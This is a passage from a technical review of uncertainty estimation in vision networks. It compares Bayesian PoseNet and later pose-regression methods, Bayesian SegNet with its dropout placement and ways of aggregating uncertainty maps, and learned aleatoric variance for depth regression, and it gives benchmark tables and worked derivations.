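|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College | 3.34 m, 5.92° | 1.92 m, 5.40° | 1.66 m, 4.86° | 1.74 m, 4.06° |
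| Street | 1.95 m, 9.02° | 3.67 m, 6.50° | 2.96 m, 6.00° | 2.14 m, 4.96° |
| Old Hospital | 5.38 m, 9.02° | 2.31 m, 5.38° | 2.62 m, 4.90° | 2.57 m, 5.14° |
| Shop Façade | 2.10 m, 10.4° | 1.46 m, 8.08° | 1.41 m, 7.18° | 1.25 m, 7.54° |
| St Mary's Church | 4.48 m, 11.3° | 2.65 m, 8.48° | 2.45 m, 7.96° | 2.11 m, 8.38° |
| Cambridge average | 3.45 m, 9.13° | 2.40 m, 6.76° | 2.22 m, 6.18° | 1.96 m, 6.02° |
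| 7 Scenes average | 0.49 m, 13.1° | 0.44 m, 10.4° | 0.45 m, 9.94° | 0.47 m, 9.81° |

Bayesian PoseNet reduced the average outdoor position error by 18%, but about 70% of that gain comes from Street. Over the other four sites the average fell only from 2.09 m to 1.92 m, and the error rose at Old Hospital. Street is also an odd scene to depend on, since copying the pose of the nearest training image gave a smaller position error there than any of the networks. Sattler and colleagues list a later version of PoseNet that beats the original at the four other sites but has a median error of 20.7 m on Street. Indoors, Bayesian PoseNet was slightly better in orientation and slightly worse in position, mostly because its position error on Pumpkin rose from 0.47 m to 0.61 m.

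On Street, fewer than five passes were enough to beat ordinary PoseNet, and the accuracy of the averaged pose levelled off at about 40. On an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card, 40 passes took 5.4 ms and 128 took 6 ms, against 5 ms for one pass of PoseNet and 95 ms for averaging 128 crops. The standard error of the variance estimate still falls from about 23% of the variance at 40 passes to 13% at 128, so the extra 0.6 ms is worthwhile if the uncertainty matters.

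### How well the uncertainty tracks the error

Kendall and Cipolla found that error on the test images rises roughly linearly with uncertainty. The slope differs considerably between scenes, however, because each scene has its own network. The same trace could correspond to an error of 1 m in one scene and 4 m in another.

To make scenes comparable, Kendall and Cipolla fitted Gamma distributions, which are right-skewed curves over positive numbers, to the position and orientation uncertainties of each scene's test images. A new image's score is the average of its position and orientation percentiles on these curves. They call it a Z-score, although that term normally means a distance from the mean in standard deviations. A score of 0.9 means that the image is more uncertain than about 90% of that scene's test images, but doesn't give the error in metres. If a robot rejects every image above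 0.95, it will reject about one in twenty images like those in the test set, whether the network's typical error is 10 cm or 10 m. Because they fitted the curves to the test images, the experiment doesn't show how stable the scores are on a new day. To estimate error in metres, a team would need to fit the relationship between uncertainty and error at each site, using images with known poses that were kept out of training.

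Kendall and Cipolla also used the score to recognise places. They ran each test image through the networks for all the scenes and assigned it to the scene with the lowest score. This was right for about 78% of images across four outdoor sites, where guessing would give 25%, and 52% across seven indoor scenes, where guessing would give 14%. They left out Street because it contains many of the other sites' landmarks. No network had learned to tell scenes apart, so the spread evidently carries some information about familiarity. At the outdoor error rate, though, a vehicle using this method would choose the wrong site for roughly one image in five. Every test image came from one of the candidate scenes, so the test did not cover places that were new to all the networks.

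Distance in the network's feature space predicted the uncertainty well, while distance from the nearest training position hardly predicted it. Some of the agreement with feature distance follows from the design, because the features come from the layer just before the pose output. The most uncertain images showed heavy occlusion by vehicles or people, motion blur, or places at the edge of the mapped area, all sensible reasons to be uncertain.

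A decade later, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test, Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error. The correlation is 1 when uncertainty sorts the images perfectly by error and 0 when it carries no information about the order. Across 18 scenes, Bayesian PoseNet averaged 0.12 for both position and orientation. It reached 0.64 for position and 0.76 for orientation at King's College, the only scene for which the 2015 paper has a separate plot of error against uncertainty. No other scene exceeded 0.27 for position. At Shop Façade the correlations were −0.28 and −0.30, so the more uncertain images tended to have smaller errors.

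The retest trained every method on one modern network instead of GoogLeNet. It also scored Bayesian PoseNet by the likelihood of its mean prediction instead of the trace, because this gave the dropout methods better correlations. Both changes should help Bayesian PoseNet or leave it comparable with its rivals, so the weak result is hard to dismiss. A correlation in one scene is therefore not a reason to expect one in the next, and each site needs its own check.

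### Scenes with several plausible poses

Photographs from two different places can look the same, for example where a façade repeats one window. The resulting uncertainty about the camera's position is aleatoric, while the spread across dropout passes represents uncertainty about the weights. At St Mary's Church, Kendall and Cipolla found that the samples for a repeated window formed several clusters at the first of GoogLeNet's intermediate outputs but only one at the final output. They took this as a sign that the deeper layers had learned to tell similar windows apart.

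In *6D Camera Relocalization in Ambiguous Scenes via Continuous Multimodal Inference*, Bui, Birdal and colleagues (2020) found that dropout samples form one cluster even when the image fits several camera poses. They rendered views from a camera circling a dining table with two indistinguishable sides and a round table with four. Dropout found 50% of the true poses for the first table and 24.8% for the second, which is about one pose per image. Their method found 96% and 99.1%. In a real room with a symmetrical meeting table, dropout found 11% of the poses to within 0.4 m, and their method found 73%. Dropout's predictions there often fell on the wrong side of the table, and because the samples cluster tightly, their spread does not indicate the error.

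Bui and colleagues' network predicts 50 candidate poses, each with its own weight and spread. A Gaussian describes the spread in position, and a Bingham distribution describes the spread in orientation. The Bingham distribution gives the same probability to q and −q, the two quaternions that represent the same rotation. With ordinary training, all 50 candidates tend to converge on the same pose. Bui and colleagues therefore direct nearly all of each update at the candidate closest to the true pose, which leaves the others free to fit similar-looking images from elsewhere.

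The highest weight does not always go to the most accurate candidate pose. On five real ambiguous scenes, the highest-weighted candidate was within 0.3 m and 20° of the truth for 68% of images, against 54% for dropout and 60% for plain PoseNet. Always choosing the best candidate, which requires knowing the true pose, would have raised the figure to 82%. A robot can close part of that gap with other evidence, such as where it was a second earlier.

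Zangeneh, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Visual Localization in Ambiguous Scenes*, removed the fixed number of candidates. Their network turns the image into a distribution over 16 numbers, draws 1,000 samples from it, and maps each sample to a pose, in about 2.3 ms on a graphics card. They train only the fifth of the samples closest to the true pose, because training on all of them would place the samples between the plausible poses, where the average error is lowest. This share has to be smaller than one divided by the number of plausible poses, so a fifth works for up to four.

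Their hardest test was a ceiling of factory-made panels. They counted an image as a success if at least 5% of the samples lay within 0.3 m and 20° of the truth. Their method succeeded on 44% of images, compared with 30% for a Bingham mixture and 6% for PoseNet. They were surprised that Bayesian PoseNet did worse than plain PoseNet on the ambiguous scenes. Their method loses accuracy elsewhere, with a median error of 17.2 m on Street.

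They also noticed that many photographs that look ambiguous to a person are not ambiguous to a network. In a room of identical chairs, their network identified the right chair, apparently from the background. When they penalised large weights during training, the network predicted poses at three chairs for the same image. Zangeneh and colleagues argue for this kind of regularisation when conditions in use will differ from training. If the background detail that identifies a chair moves, a network that relies on it will be confidently wrong.

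### Limits of predicting the pose directly

Sattler and colleagues' analysis shows that pose regression is close to image retrieval, because a network's prediction equals the pose it would give for a similar training image plus a learned offset. They compared pose regression with DenseVLAD, which finds the most similar training images using hand-designed features and needs no training on the site. No pose regression method of the time consistently beat it. A version of DenseVLAD that interpolates between the poses of the 20 most similar images had a smaller position error than Bayesian PoseNet at three of four sites: 1.48 m against 1.74 m at King's College, 0.90 m against 1.25 m at Shop Façade, and 1.62 m against 2.11 m at St Mary's Church.

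PoseNet remained far less accurate than geometric methods even with many more training images. On a rendered model of Shop Façade, its median error fell from 1.19 m with 203 training images to 0.68 m with 9,412. The geometric method Active Search had an error of 0.01 m with the original 203 images.

Zangeneh and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the older methods give a warning when an image does not belong to the map, because retrieval finds only weak similarities and point matching finds few consistent matches. The system can then withhold a pose estimate. A pose network gives no such warning unless its builders add an uncertainty estimate.

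### Accuracy in 2025

Pose regression has become much more accurate since then. In *GRLoc*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) report median errors of 37 cm and 0.68° averaged over King's College, Old Hospital, Shop Façade and St Mary's Church. Bayesian PoseNet averaged 1.92 m and 6.28° over the same four sites, about five times the position error and nine times the orientation error. On 7 Scenes, GRLoc's errors are 2.75 cm and 0.75°, but they were measured against more recent ground truth and so aren't directly comparable with the 47 cm from 2015. GRLoc takes 37 ms per prediction.

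GRLoc divides the image into 256 patches and predicts a viewing direction and a 3D point for each. A fixed geometric calculation then finds the camera pose that fits them best. At Shop Façade this gave errors of 15 cm and 0.48°, while the same network trained to output the pose directly gave 39 cm and 1.67°. GRLoc also trains on many views rendered from a 3D reconstruction of the site, which fill in places where nobody took a photograph.

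Li and colleagues found that position and orientation compete, and that a separate network for each works best. Kendall and colleagues had found the opposite in 2015, when networks trained on position or orientation alone did worse than one trained on both.

Geometric methods remain ahead. Scene coordinate regression predicts the 3D position of each image patch, then solves for the camera pose. GLACE, which uses this approach, has an average error of 12 cm and 0.3° on the same four sites. GRLoc reaches 11 cm and 0.25° after a refinement step that compares the photograph with a rendering of the site. Relative pose regression predicts the offset from retrieved reference images, which avoids retraining for each site. Reloc3r, a network of this type, averages 38 cm and 0.52°. *GeLoc3r* (2025) extends Reloc3r and tests the extended network on both benchmarks without training on either.

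These are all medians, so half the images have larger errors, and a robot still needs to know which ones.

### Later estimates of localisation uncertainty

Several methods replaced the spread of dropout passes, but Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Guided Dropout for Robust Visual Localization in Dynamic Environments*, kept it. They applied dropout to the image, guiding it so that the network ignores movable objects such as cars, and then used the spread in an optimisation over the whole trajectory. Average errors on RobotCar, a dataset of repeated drives through Oxford, were 9.98 m and 3.63°. These were 63% and 47% lower than earlier results, but the position error is still far too large to keep a car in its lane.

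*HR-APR* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checks a pose network's prediction against the training images without changing the network. It finds the training images within 1.5 m of the predicted position outdoors, or 0.2 m indoors, and compares their features with those of the new photograph. If none are similar, it marks the pose as unreliable. The check works with any pose network and needs only one pass through it.

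Discarding unreliable poses raises accuracy but leaves many images without a pose. With the pose network DFNet, the share of poses within 0.25 m and 2° in the indoor scene Fire rose from 46.5% to 92.3%, but only 21% of the images remained. At Old Hospital, 13% remained, and no pose met this threshold before or after the check. Across all scenes, between 13% and 75% of the images passed. Liu and colleagues therefore also suggest keeping every image and using more refinement steps on the doubtful ones. This reduced the computation needed for refinement by 27.4% indoors and 15.2% outdoors at the same accuracy.

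The 2025 retest compared these methods with a new one from Zangeneh and colleagues, who train one network to compress a pose into a short code and another to rebuild the pose from the code and the image. The two networks become consistent with each other only on data like the training set, so a disagreement between them indicates an unfamiliar image. The table gives rank correlations with the position error and then the orientation error. The last column covers a test walk on a university campus that only partly overlapped the training route and took place in different light, with median position errors above 20 m.

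| Method | Average of 18 scenes | King's College | Shop Façade | Campus, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian PoseNet | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.64, 0.76 | −0.28, −0.30 | 0.10, 0.03 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.12, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.41 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.58, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.43 |
| Zangeneh and colleagues (2025) | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.06, −0.17 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.62, 0.52 |

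The newer methods are better on average and much better on the campus, where a warning matters most. None is reliable everywhere, and the best one on average is the worst at King's College. On the campus, the new method's uncertainty stopped rising once errors became very large. Excluding errors above 50 m raised the method's correlations to 0.75 and 0.67, but a robot cannot do this because its true errors are unknown.

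*CoordiNet* (Moreau et al., 2021) trains one network with a single loss to output both the pose and its expected error. A Kalman filter then uses both to track the vehicle over time, combining its predicted motion with each new pose. On a 1.9 km loop through a busy urban area, the system had a median error of 29 cm and ran at 18 frames per second.

A filter needs uncertainties that match the size of the actual errors, so it can't use Bayesian PoseNet's percentile, which is only a rank. Suppose the motion estimate puts a car at 10 m along a road with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the camera puts it at 14 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The filter weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance and gets 10.8 m. If the network gives a standard deviation of 1 m when its typical error is 2 m, the filter gets 12 m instead.

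In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the learned approach at several points in a localisation system. *Monocular Visual Odometry without Calibration or Test-time Optimization* (2025) estimates motion between frames and predicts one uncertainty u for rotation and another for translation. The loss for each is error × exp(−u) + u, which is lowest when exp(u) equals the expected error. Overstating the uncertainty raises the second term, and understating it raises the first.

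*U-ViLAR* (2025), a localisation method for driving, estimates a probability distribution over sideways position, position along the road, and heading, and measures the uncertainty of each by its entropy. Separate measures are useful because lane markings on a straight road often fix a car's sideways position but not its position along the road. The method then uses the distribution to weight candidate poses in a second, more precise matching step.

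*UQ-Loc* (2026) estimates uncertainty for the individual points that determine the pose, instead of for the pose itself. It predicts a 3D position and a covariance for each small block of a laser scan. It then finds the pose with RANSAC, which computes many trial poses from a few random points each and keeps the one that the most other points agree with. UQ-Loc measures agreement relative to each point's predicted uncertainty, so a point that is uncertain along one direction can still constrain the pose in other directions. In its ablation study, the predicted covariances and the modified RANSAC each improved pose accuracy.

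## Semantic segmentation: Bayesian SegNet and per-pixel uncertainty

PoseNet makes one prediction per photograph, but a segmentation network makes one per pixel, so Monte Carlo dropout gives it a map of uncertainties. Kendall and colleagues applied the method to SegNet and named the result Bayesian SegNet. It was far more accurate than SegNet on CamVid, mostly because of dropout during training, and its uncertainty map did well at separating correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones. But a vehicle has to judge objects and whole images, and working out their uncertainty from the pixel uncertainties is harder.

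### How SegNet labels an image

SegNet has an encoder, which condenses the image, and a decoder, which expands it back to full size. The encoder uses the 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG-16, which slide small filters over the image to detect patterns. After every few layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height. The decoder has 13 corresponding layers in reverse order, and a final softmax gives class probabilities for each pixel.

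Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2×2 window but discards its position, which blurs thin objects such as poles. SegNet's encoder therefore records the position. The decoder puts the value back there, and further filters fill in the gaps. In an example from *SegNet* (2015), storing these positions for one layer takes 0.17 MB, while storing the layer's full output would take 11 MB.

Road, sky and buildings cover most of the pixels in CamVid, so a network could do well in training while misclassifying cyclists. To prevent this, the training loss weights each class by the median class frequency divided by that class's frequency. In SegNet-Basic, a small version with four encoder and four decoder units, the weighting raised the average accuracy per class from 54.6% to 62.0% but lowered the share of all pixels labelled correctly from 84.0% to 82.7%.

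The weighting also distorts the probabilities. A weighted loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the class's true probability times its weight. Suppose pixels with a certain appearance are road 90% of the time and cyclist 10% of the time, and the weights are 0.2 and 5. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in the ratio 0.18 to 0.50, so a perfectly trained network gives a 74% probability of cyclist. Averaging over dropout passes does not undo this, so calibrated probabilities require a correction afterwards.

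### Where to put the dropout

Dropout after every convolutional layer made the network learn very slowly, so Kendall and colleagues tried six lighter placements in SegNet-Basic with a dropout rate of 0.5. The table gives the mean IoU on CamVid. "Dropout off" is the usual test-time procedure, with all units active and the weights scaled.

| Dropout after | Test images, dropout off | Test images, 50 passes | Training images |
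|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | – | 92.7% |
| Every encoder unit | 53.4% | 54.0% | 86.3% |
| Every decoder unit | 48.8% | 46.1% | 92.4% |
| Every encoder and decoder unit | 54.2% | 54.0% | 80.6% |
| The four central units | 55.7% | 55.8% | 85.9% |
| The deepest encoder unit only | 53.1% | 53.2% | 91.2% |
| The last decoder unit only | 46.9% | 46.8% | 92.3% |

Without dropout, the network scored 92.7% on its 367 training images but half that on the test images, so it was severely overfitting. Central dropout added 9.3 points with dropout off at test time, and sampling 50 passes with dropout on added another 0.1. Nearly all the gain therefore came from training with dropout, and sampling mainly supplied the uncertainty map. With dropout in the decoder only, sampling made the result worse.

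Kendall and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect edges and corners, which any plausible model would detect in the same way, so randomness there only does harm. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that dropout throughout the network over-regularises a model of this size. The researchers chose where to put dropout by segmentation accuracy and compared the uncertainty maps only by eye, judging them similar, so the experiment does not show that central dropout gives the best uncertainty.

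The full Bayesian SegNet has 26 layers, with dropout after its six central encoder and decoder units. Each pixel's label is the class with the highest softmax output averaged over the dropout passes. The variance of a class's softmax output over the passes is the uncertainty for that class, and the published maps show the overall uncertainty, which is the mean of these variances over all classes.

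Averaging the variance over classes hides which classes are uncertain. The earlier pixel had pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 across passes, a variance of 0.107. If the remaining probability in each pass went to cyclist, that class has the same variance and the other nine have none, so the overall uncertainty is 0.019. A pixel with the same split between tree and building gets the same figure. A planner that must avoid people would do better to use the pedestrian variance directly.

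### Accuracy and running time

On CamVid, Bayesian SegNet reached a mean IoU of 63.1%, compared with 50.2% for SegNet. The gain came from classes of small or thin objects. Accuracy rose from 29.5% to 67.9% on traffic signs, from 27.8% to 50.8% on poles, from 30.7% to 54.6% on cyclists and from 57.2% to 73.8% on pedestrians. It fell from 88.0% to 80.4% on buildings and from 97.6% to 93.8% on road, and the share of all pixels labelled correctly dropped from 88.6% to 86.9%. This is probably a good trade for driving, though the lower accuracy on road is a drawback.

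This comparison mixes the effects of dropout in training and sampling at test time. Results on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, separate them better. Kendall and colleagues took two networks that other groups had already trained with dropout and ran 50 passes with the same weights. The IoU of FCN-8 rose from 62.2% to 65.4% and that of Dilation Network from 71.3% to 73.1%. SegNet's rose from 59.1% to 60.5%. So sampling can improve accuracy by a few points in some networks, even though it did almost nothing for SegNet-Basic on CamVid. Many networks already include the dropout that sampling requires. *SegNet*, for instance, added it to the deeper layers of every network in its benchmark to prevent overfitting.

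With more than about six passes, sampling labelled a larger share of pixels correctly than the ordinary procedure, and it stopped improving at about 40. On a Titan X graphics card, SegNet took 35 ms per image and Bayesian SegNet took 90 ms with 10 passes, or about 6 ms for each extra pass. PoseNet's extra passes take much less time, because SegNet has to rerun everything after its first dropout layer, including the whole decoder. If the time per pass stayed the same, 40 passes would take about 270 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 4 m. Ten passes are faster but give a noisy estimate of the variance.

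### How well the map finds wrong pixels

To test the uncertainty estimates, Kendall and colleagues sorted all test pixels by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident ones. SUN RGB-D is a set of indoor images with 37 classes.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy on CamVid | Accuracy on SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 10% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Most confident 50% | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Most confident 90% | 89.5% | 79.0% |
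| All | 86.7% | 75.4% |

Uncertainty ranks the pixels well. On CamVid, 13.3% of all pixels are wrong, and about 94% of these errors lie in the less confident half. Errors in the more confident half make up only 0.75% of all pixels. Uncertainty is less effective for rejecting pixels. Discarding the most uncertain tenth removes about 29% of the errors, and about 60% of the discarded pixels were correct. Even the most confident tenth contains about 50 wrong pixels per image.

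The table has no column for an ordinary softmax, which also tends to be less confident on wrong pixels. Kendall and colleagues compared softmax uncertainty with sampling-based uncertainty only on example images, so their experiment does not show how much of the ranking quality depends on sampling.

Uncertainty was high at the borders between classes, on objects that were distant or partly hidden, and on classes that look alike. On CamVid it was often high for cyclists, who resemble pedestrians, and in indoor scenes it was high for chairs and sofas. Average uncertainty was also higher for rare classes and for classes with low accuracy. Traffic signs and cyclists had the most, and road and sky had little.

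Epistemic uncertainty should be high on rare classes, but the high uncertainty at class borders is harder to explain because much of it is aleatoric. Part of the reason is how the softmax converts scores to probabilities. Suppose that dropout shifts the score gap between two classes up or down by 1. Around a gap of 0, the softmax then gives 27% or 73%, a variance of 0.053. Around a gap of 5, it gives 98.2% or 99.8%, a variance of 0.00006. The scores vary equally in both cases, yet the softmax variance is almost 900 times larger at the ambiguous pixel. A map of softmax variance will therefore have high values wherever class scores are close, whatever the cause. Kendall and Gal later added a learned noise term to the class scores to represent ambiguity in the input separately.

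### Errors come in patches

Per-pixel probabilities alone are not enough to determine how likely it is that a pedestrian is ahead of a car. Suppose 1,000 neighbouring pixels each have a 50% probability of being pedestrian. If the pixels were independent, the chance that none of them is pedestrian would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In reality their labels are strongly correlated, so the chance that nobody is there may be one half, even though the map of pixel probabilities is the same in both cases.

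Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, replace the separate pixel probabilities with one distribution over the whole label map. Their network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the raw class scores of all pixels, with a covariance matrix that describes which scores rise and fall together. For a CamVid image this matrix would have 1.9 million rows and columns, or 3.6 trillion entries, so they write it as PPᵀ + D, where D is diagonal and P has only a few columns. With ten columns, as in their experiments on medical scans, P would have about 19 million entries. One run of the network gives the distribution, and drawing samples from it takes little extra compute.

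Monteiro and colleagues tested their model on a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely correct labellings, which differ only in whether the middle seven pixels are all on or all off. The best possible log-likelihood is log ½, or −0.69, but a model that treats the pixels independently can reach only 7 log ½, or −4.85. They measured −4.87 for a version with no correlations, whose samples were grainy noise in the middle, and −0.93 for their full model, whose samples were nearly always one of the two correct lines.

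The model was tested on lung scans that four radiologists had each marked. Its sampled masks came much closer to the radiologists' range of opinions than an ordinary network's single answer did. The generalised energy distance, which is zero when two sets of masks have the same distribution, was 0.225 for the model and 0.607 for the ordinary network. However, the samples varied too much, with an average disagreement of 0.609 between samples and 0.399 between radiologists. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible learned distribution that can represent more complicated dependencies between pixels.

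Joint modelling helps most when whole objects are ambiguous. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) trained networks on street scenes from the video game GTA5 after randomly switching labels such as "person" and "car" to a second version of the class one time in three. The correlation between each method's aleatoric map and the places where labels were ambiguous was 0.70 for stochastic segmentation networks, 0.28 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.27 for an ensemble of five networks. Dropout and the ensemble scored lower because they concentrated their uncertainty at object borders. The joint models did poorly at picking out badly segmented images, however, so a method can represent ambiguity well and still miss failures.

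Dropout passes do contain some joint information across pixels. Each pass applies one set of weights to the whole image, so a pedestrian may appear in one pass and be absent from the next. Computing the variance pixel by pixel discards this information.

### From a map to one score

To decide whether to trust an image, a system has to reduce the uncertainty map to a single number. This is usually the average over all pixels, which is dominated by object borders. If a bus fills 200 by 150 pixels and has a border 4 pixels wide with an entropy of 0.5 bits per pixel, the border contributes about 1,370 bits, even though only the outline is slightly uncertain. A completely ambiguous pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels, at 1 bit per pixel, contributes only 250 bits, so the image with the bus appears more worrying when judged by the average.

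Kahl and colleagues found the same effect in lung scans, where the summed uncertainty increased with nodule size. They tested two alternatives. Patch aggregation slides a 10 by 10 pixel window over the image and keeps the highest total. In the example, the pedestrian scores 100 and the bus at most 32, so they are ranked correctly. Threshold aggregation averages only the scores above a cut-off. They set this cut-off from the typical share of the image that objects cover in validation data.

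Neither aggregation method was always better. Kahl and colleagues measured how well total dropout uncertainty (the predictive entropy) distinguished unfamiliar nodules from familiar ones. They used AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a shift to malignant nodules, AUROC was 0.90 with patches and 0.74 with the threshold. For a shift in nodule texture, it was 0.46 with patches and 0.61 with the threshold. Changing the aggregation thus mattered more than most refinements of the uncertainty method would, and it takes almost no extra work to try because the uncertainty maps already exist. Kahl and colleagues recommend testing several methods on each dataset.

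Good aggregation doesn't help, however, if the uncertainty map is uninformative. Kahl and colleagues also tested whether the networks trained on GTA5 were more uncertain about real streets from Cityscapes. With scores summed over the whole image, the mutual information from dropout had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, and total entropy from dropout had 0.68. An ensemble reached 0.90, and test-time augmentation, which compares predictions for flipped and slightly noisy copies of the image, reached 0.94. The dropout figures come from one network with dropout at the end of each of its branches, so another placement might do better. Even so, 0.51 is a poor result for mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

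A larger comparison, by Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, used dropout maps in ten settings, from tissue slides to street scenes. The plain average was close to guessing at detecting unfamiliar images in six of the ten. Two kinds of score did better overall:

- Class-based scores average the uncertainty within each predicted class and then combine the classes. Giving every class equal weight stops large objects from dominating. The weakness, in a street, is that a pedestrian whom the network has labelled as road counts towards the average for road, where thousands of confident pixels dilute the signal.
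- Spatial scores measure the pattern of the uncertainty, for instance how much of it lies along sharp edges. On real streets, the maps from a network trained on GTA5 were visibly blurrier than on game images, and the edge score separated the two sets clearly.

Guarino and colleagues also point out that threshold averages can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. With a cut-off of 0.7, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 give a score of 0.9, because only the first counts. Adding 0.1 to both lowers the score to 0.875, because both now count. Threshold averages came last at detecting unfamiliar images, although they did well at finding badly segmented ones in some datasets. No score was best in every test, and the plain average was competitive on the street scenes. The researchers therefore propose a combined score, which fits a distribution to several of these measures on familiar images and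 flags images that fall outside it. This requires a large, representative set of familiar images.

Another approach compares the sampled label maps directly, without an uncertainty map. The Dice score measures the overlap of two masks, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with nothing in common. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, averaged it over all pairs of predictions for an image. If five of ten dropout passes find a pedestrian and five do not, 25 of the 45 pairs have a pedestrian Dice score of zero, however small the pedestrian is. The pairwise score depends on which pixels change together across samples, information that a per-pixel variance map loses. On CT and MRI scans, many from hospitals or scanners that the networks had not trained on, the pairwise score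 from an ensemble of five networks was consistently the best way to find failed segmentations.

Zenk and colleagues also tried excluding a band 4 pixels wide along every predicted border before averaging. This removes the bias towards large objects, but in a street scene it would also remove most of a thin pole. Their pairwise score seems better suited to driving, though all their evidence is medical. Segmentation of a street with 19 classes and dozens of objects can go slightly wrong in many more ways than segmentation of a scan with one organ.

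### Scoring whole masks

Newer segmentation models can score each object from the start. Given a prompt such as a click on an object, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces three candidate masks and estimates the IoU of each. A click on a person's shirt could mean the shirt or the person, so SAM has a source of uncertainty that SegNet lacks.

Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2025), in *UncertainSAM*, train small three-layer networks on SAM's internal features. One predicts the mask's IoU. Others predict how much the IoU would improve with a larger version of SAM, with more clicks, or with the best of the three candidate masks instead of the one SAM scores highest. Unlike a single uncertainty value, these latter predictions each suggest a particular remedy.

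To test the IoU prediction, they corrected the most uncertain masks first and measured how fast the average IoU rose, on a scale from 0% for the worst possible order to 100% for the best. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, their method scored 90.0%, SAM's own estimate 79.6% and the average entropy of the mask's pixels 74.3%. Their method also scored highest on the other four datasets, including one for which they used networks trained on different data. On COCO, its correlation with the true IoU was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for SAM's estimate. The correlation for entropy, which should fall as IoU rises, was −0.30, where −1 would be perfect. Pixel entropy, which most of the aggregation methods start from, was therefore the weakest guide to mask quality.

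Predicting the benefit of a larger model worked less well. The direct prediction beat pixel entropy on four of the five datasets, mostly by a few points, but was clearly worse on DAVIS, the smallest. The approach's main advantage is speed. The small networks added 4 ms to the 437 ms that the large SAM needs per image on a modest graphics card, while using five altered copies of the image raised the total to 2.2 seconds. Sampling is still possible with such models. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) ran ten dropout passes through a decoder on top of SAM2, the successor to SAM.

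A learned score of this kind reflects which masks tended to be poor in its training data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to drop for a type of failure that never occurred there. SAM's masks also have no class labels, so a high score indicates a good outline but not whether the object is a pedestrian or a street sign.

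## Depth regression: learning the noise and sampling the model

Basic Monte Carlo dropout assumes the same noise variance, 1/τ, at every pixel. This is a poor fit for depth, because the distance to a bookcase 2 m away is far easier to measure than the distance to a shop window at the end of a street. Kendall and Gal instead had the network predict a noise level for each pixel. They also kept dropout on at test time, so that one model estimates both the noise in the data and the uncertainty in its own weights.

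### A loss that needs no uncertainty labels

The last layer has two outputs per pixel, a depth ŷ and a log variance s = log σ². Nobody can label the second output, because a dataset holds one measured depth per pixel and no record of how much that measurement might have varied. The training loss fills the gap. It assumes that the true depth y follows a bell curve around the prediction,

p(y) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − ŷ)² / 2σ²).

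The negative logarithm of this, without its constant, is the loss for one pixel:

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this way of training neural networks in 1994. Raising the variance shrinks the first term and increases the second. For a pixel with an error of 2 m, the two terms add up as follows.

| Predicted variance | Error term | Log term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
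| 1 m² | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 m² | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 16 m² | 0.125 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

The derivative with respect to σ² is zero when σ² = (y − ŷ)², so the best variance is the squared error, here 4 m². On a new image the error is unknown, but the network gives similar-looking pixels similar outputs, and the best shared variance for them is their average squared error. If four similar pixels on a shop window have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 m, the best shared variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3 m², or a standard deviation of about 1.7 m.

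If the network predicts s = log σ² instead of σ², the loss becomes ½ exp(−s)(y − ŷ)² + ½ s. The exponential is always positive, so the network can output any real number for s, and training never divides by zero.

The factor exp(−s) also changes what the network learns about depth. If a laser scanner often returns wrong depths from windows, the network can learn to predict a higher variance there, which reduces the bad labels' influence on its weights. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation.

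Their experiments used the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, because they typically found that absolute errors work better than squared ones for regression in vision. With scale b, the loss is |y − ŷ|/b + log b, which is smallest when b equals the absolute error. For the same 2 m error, the loss is 2.00 at b = 1, 1.69 at b = 2 and 1.89 at b = 4. The variance of a Laplace distribution is 2b², so code that treats b as the standard deviation understates it by 29%.

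### Adding the two uncertainties

With dropout on, pass t gives a depth ŷₜ and a variance σₜ². According to that pass, the true depth is ŷₜ plus noise of variance σₜ², so the average of y² is ŷₜ² + σₜ². Averaging this over T passes and subtracting the square of the mean depth gives the total variance:

Var(y) ≈ [ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)² ] + (1/T) Σ σₜ².

The bracketed term is the variance of the sampled depths, which is the epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the mean predicted variance, which is the aleatoric uncertainty.

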